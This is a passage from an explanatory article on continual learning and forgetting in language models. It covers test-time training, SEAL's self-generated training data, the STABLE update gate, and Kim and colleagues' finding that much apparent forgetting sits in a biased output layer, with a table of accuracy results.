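CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, comes closer to measuring only what is learned from the examples. It has just 76,000 weights and trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes, starting from random values each time, so none of its success can come from earlier training. Its designers did, however, build some useful assumptions into the network's structure. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

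Test-time training updates a model's weights to solve a single puzzle. The contests don't test whether what the model learned helps it solve the next puzzle, or which other tasks it can still do after the update.

### Many updates in a row

A model that keeps learning while in use would need to update its weights repeatedly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a weight update on both the passage and the list then stores the information in the model. These implications resemble the inferences added in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, but SEAL also uses rewards to train the model to write more useful material.

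SEAL had no protection against forgetting. As it trained a model on one passage after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed update for signs of forgetting and, if necessary, rejects it or scales it down. This protects stability but somewhat reduces plasticity, since the model can't learn from an update that the gate rejects.

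Training repeatedly on the same material can be just as harmful. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a Llama model with a billion weights for 100 passes over a set of documents. The model's predictions of the text improved steadily and then levelled off, which usually indicates successful training. But its recall of the facts in the documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Its accuracy on unrelated tasks fell sharply within the first five to ten passes and never recovered.

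The best time to stop training was therefore early, but the usual training measure did not show this. Even by then, the model would already have lost some of its other skills. The models in this study could learn facts about frequently mentioned people and places for a while, but they barely learned facts about rarely mentioned ones. This is consistent with a learnability threshold.

Zucchet and colleagues saw similar damage in their small models. Fine-tuning on information about new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones. The models also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data, and began doing so when they started to learn individual facts.

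### Where the forgetting happens

A model that answers a question about old material wrongly may still retain that material. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated a model's output layer, which turns its internal representation of a text into an answer, from the rest of the network. They trained models on sequences of classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic or identifying what a bank customer wants, and then looked for forgetting in three places.

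Forgetting appeared severe when measured by the models' own answers, largely because the output layer had become biased towards the most recent categories. A new classifier, trained on the internal representations while the rest of the network stayed fixed, showed almost no forgetting. A third measure, which checked how well the representations of different categories still separated without using a trained classifier, gave a result in between.

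To find out how much of the loss they could reverse, Kim and colleagues froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer on the old tasks. The table gives average accuracy at the end of the sequence, in per cent, for four ways of training. Models that trained on all the tasks at once averaged 96.4%, and the last column is the share of the gap to that figure that retraining closed:

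| Training method | Own answers | Output layer retrained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 11.1 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| L2KD | 40.7 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| PCLL | 41.6 | 94.5 | 96.6 |

L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL protect earlier learning by rehearsing old material or by training the model to imitate an earlier teacher. The answers of models trained with these methods suggested that more than half of what they had learned was gone, but nearly all of it was recoverable. Without such protection, some of the loss remained after retraining. On one set of tasks, which involved identifying how two names in a sentence are related, the remaining loss was about 44 points, but on another set of the same kind it was almost zero.

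Retraining the output layer uses examples from the old tasks, so the higher scores measure what can be recovered. Someone using the model without that retraining would still get the wrong answers. A more practical version, which used about one stored example per category, raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and method.

The new classifier's near-perfect result doesn't show that the model retained what it learned from the sequence. In the models built for classification, such a classifier did almost as well before the model had trained on a task as afterwards, with an average difference of less than 5 points. Much of the information the classifier used was therefore in the model from the start. The retrained output layer is better evidence of retention, because under that measure, training on a task still raised accuracy on it by 71 to 76 points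 on average.

The choice of measure can also change which training method looks best. Kim and colleagues used a set of bank customers' questions to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that learns a small add-on instead of changing all the weights. Judged by the models' answers, LoRA seemed to cause as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, and both lost more than 82 points on earlier tasks. Inside the network, LoRA lost about half as much of the old structure as full fine-tuning did, but it also gained less than half as much from the new tasks.
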